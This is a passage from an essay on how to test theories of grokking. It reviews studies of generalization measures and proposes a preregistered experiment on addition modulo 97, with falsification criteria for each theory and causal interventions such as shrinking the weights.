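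*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against the averaging because a theory should be judged by its worst failures, and an average can hide them. The researchers tested 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks. For every two combinations of settings that differed in one respect, they calculated how often each measure wrongly predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink. In its worst case, every measure was wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be wrong half the time.

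The measures worked better for some kinds of change than for others. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures did best when only the learning rate changed. None was reliable across all changes of depth or width. Width was a hard test because changing it had little effect, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise. Dziugaite and colleagues don't expect a useful theory to hold in every setting, and they use the worst cases to show where its limits are.

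### Later tests

Both studies compared networks that had finished training, but a theory of grokking needs a measure that is also reliable during training. To test this, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained a standard image network on small pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. After training accuracy reached 100%, the path norm slowly fell under one common optimizer and rose under another with the same learning rate. Test error stayed on a similar scale in both cases. A norm that falls during a plateau may therefore reflect the optimizer rather than progress toward generalization.

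Zhang and Louis recommend a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the probability that random weights would fit the training data. It correctly ranked three image datasets by difficulty, which a popular alternative failed to do. But the bound depends on the data and the architecture, not on the network's current weights, so it would have the same value before and after a grokking jump.

Sharpness has also predicted generalization less well in tests since 2019. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tested it on GPT-2, an early language model, and found it unreliable. With the AdamW optimizer, sharper solutions tended to have smaller generalization gaps. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) follows the approach of Dziugaite and colleagues, checking whether measures fail when a single setting, such as weight decay, changes, as well as how they perform on average.

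### An experiment on addition modulo 97

One experiment could apply these lessons to grokking and test several theories on the same training runs. It would use addition modulo 97 as the task and a network small enough to train many times.

The experimenters would vary four things:

- The training share would be 20, 30, 40, 50 or 70% of the table.
- Weight decay would be zero or one of three positive values. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold for forming the waves that networks use for modular addition, so the values should lie on both sides of any such threshold.
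- The starting weights would be one, two, four or eight times their standard size.
- Each combination would have 20 runs, made up of five random choices of training entries and four random starting points for each.

This comes to 1,600 runs. The experimenters would then repeat them all with every answer in the table replaced by a random number from 0 to 96, which leaves no rule to learn. These runs would provide failures at every setting, in addition to the real-table runs that fail because of too little data or unsuitable weight decay. The total would be 3,200 runs, about half of the 6,500 in Bi and colleagues' first set.

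Plain gradient descent would be the best choice of optimizer, since some of the theories assume it. The calculations should use high-precision arithmetic and a softmax that avoids rounding to zero, so that rounding errors can't stall training.

For each run, the experimenters would record when training accuracy and test accuracy first reach 99%. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the later time to the earlier one. The experimenters should also report both times, because a setting that halves the time to memorize doubles the ratio if the time to generalize stays the same. If a run hasn't generalized by the end, they should record its time to generalize as "longer than the run", since the network might still generalize with more training.

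Most importantly, the experimenters would use half of the settings to fix all constants and thresholds, then publish their predictions for the other half before training those networks. They would calculate every measure from the weights and the training data alone, at times chosen in advance, such as 2, 4 and 8 times as long as the network takes to memorize that data. Measuring "1,000 steps before the jump" would require already knowing when the jump happens.

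A measure would pass if, while test accuracy is still near chance, it could distinguish runs that will generalize from runs that never will, and do so better than a forecast based only on the training settings. Stronger weight decay, for example, may both shrink the weight norm and make generalization happen earlier. The norm would then predict the jump across settings without causing it. Comparing runs with identical settings removes this problem.

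### Results that would count against each theory

| Claim | What its supporters would have to predict | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A falling norm or improving stability signals generalization | How much the measure improves in runs that will generalize | It improves just as much in runs that never do |
| Grokking is a move to a shorter description | The description shrinks before or during the jump | It shrinks just as much without a jump, or the jump comes without any shrinking |
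| Weight decay sets the time of the jump | The delay at each new setting | The delay changes by the wrong amount |
| Generalization requires leaving the kernel regime | Which runs will change their features, and when | Test accuracy jumps while the features stay fixed |
| The jump is a phase transition | How the change sharpens with the size of the system | It stays equally broad |
| A falling learning coefficient drives the jump | When the estimated coefficient starts to fall | It changes only after the jump |

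Lyu and colleagues' formula for the delay gives the most exact prediction, with no fitted constants. Doubling the starting weights should add (ln 2)/λ to the time of the jump, where λ is the weight decay. With λ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.1, each doubling should add about 6,900 steps, and with half the weight decay it should add about 13,900. If a doubling added only 1,000 steps, or 50,000, the formula would be wrong about the delay. Their theorem is about very large starting weights, so an error that shrinks as the starting weights grow would be less damaging than one that persists. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) sets a similar test of whether measured learning times can predict the model size at which grokking begins.

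After memorization, the replace-one version of hypothesis stability equals the expected test loss, so a test based on it would pass whether or not stability explains anything. That test isn't severe by the philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard, which requires that a false hypothesis would probably fail. The weight norm and the condition number that Oneto and colleagues used could fail, so they are better candidates for the experiment.

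Random answers provide a baseline for description length, because almost no set of them for half of the table can be described in much less than the 31,000 bits needed to store it. If a network trained on the real table compresses to 20,000 bits while its test accuracy is still 1%, it must have found some regularity in the answers, even though the generalization bound would still rule nothing out. The compressed networks of DeMoss and colleagues were probably several times larger than this, so compression methods would have to improve before this could be tested.

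Testing for a phase transition requires more than one prime, so the experimenters would have to repeat part of the experiment at larger primes, such as 197 and 397, with enough training steps for the larger tables. Bi and colleagues say their claim would have been refuted if the change hadn't sharpened as the prime increased, if the crossings had drifted, or if the fluctuations had leveled off. But at each setting, all 50 of their seeds shared the same training entries. Varying the entries would show whether the boundary depends only on the share of the table used for training or also on which sums the network sees.

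If the learning coefficient changed only after the jump, Watanabe's theorems would still hold and the coefficient could still describe the new solution, but it couldn't explain why the network left the old one. An early change wouldn't be enough to explain the jump either, because simpler quantities may change just as early. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) tests a new early signal on addition modulo 37, where the ordinary weight norm gave a slightly earlier signal. Any new measure should therefore have to outperform the weight norm.

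### Changing the supposed cause

Even a measure that predicts every jump might only correlate with the real cause. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of support vector machines, which choose the maximum-margin line. A provable bound on the error of these machines contains the norm of the learned weights, and it may match the actual error well. But the norm only reflects how the data and the algorithm interact, and rescaling the weights after training doesn't change the error.

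An intervention changes the supposed cause and as little else as possible. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) tests the idea that the delay before grokking is the time training takes to find the right subspace, a small set of directions in which the task has a general solution. When the networks started in this subspace, with nothing else changed, the median time to grok fell from 64,050 steps to 150. The closer they started to it, the shorter the delay. When the researchers removed the subspace, accuracy stopped at a ceiling they had calculated beforehand, and the networks never grokked.

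This is much stronger evidence than a curve that moves before the jump. But it doesn't show why the search takes so long, because a network that starts close to the answer should finish early whether the usual delay comes from weight decay, weak gradients or unsuitable starting features.

One could test whether weight decay causes the delay by shrinking all the weights right after memorization to the size they would otherwise reach much later. In the networks covered by Lyu and colleagues' theorem, this doesn't change which answers the network gives. If the slow shrinking causes the delay, most of the delay should disappear. If the delay stays the same, their explanation is wrong for that network. In a complementary test, Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by rescaling the output while the starting weights stayed large.

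Interventions have side effects too. Shrinking the weights also makes the network less confident, so the training loss rises and the gradients become larger. Larger gradients alone could speed up learning. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar problem with adding a measure to the training loss as a penalty. The penalty may make training harder in unrelated ways, or it may have no effect because the optimizer already favors the same solutions. A useful control for shrinking the weights would raise the training loss by the same amount without changing their size, for instance by adding a little noise to them.

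### What no experiment can settle

A generalization bound is a theorem, so no training run that meets its assumptions can refute it. Experiments can show only whether the bound is informative about a particular network.

Suppose the experiment went as well as possible for Lyu and colleagues, with their formula predicting every delay to within 10%, while norms and condition numbers improved equally in runs that generalized and runs that didn't. Someone who thinks existing theory is enough could cite the classical half of Lyu and colleagues' explanation, and someone who thinks a new theory is needed could cite the half that analyzes training. The two would agree about every measurement but differ on whether "existing theory" includes work that combines old theorems with new ones, and on which of the four meanings of "explains" they have in mind.

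Whether average or worst-case performance matters more also depends partly on what people want from a theory. An engineer deciding when to stop training may be satisfied with a measure that is right 74% of the time, but a scientist looking for the cause of generalization has reason to care about the cases where it is always wrong.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a way of judging research programs that doesn't depend on whether people call them new. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, a program's supporters keep a hard core of claims and adjust a protective belt of additional assumptions when results go against them. When the weight norm rose in their linear experiment, Oneto and colleagues blamed the looseness of norm-based bounds and kept the broader claim. If a dynamical theory wrongly predicted a delay, its supporters could similarly blame the optimizer or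 starting weights that were too small. Lakatos allowed such adjustments but asked whether each new version of the theory predicted something unexpected, and whether the prediction came true. Experiments can answer both questions for learning theory and its rivals.
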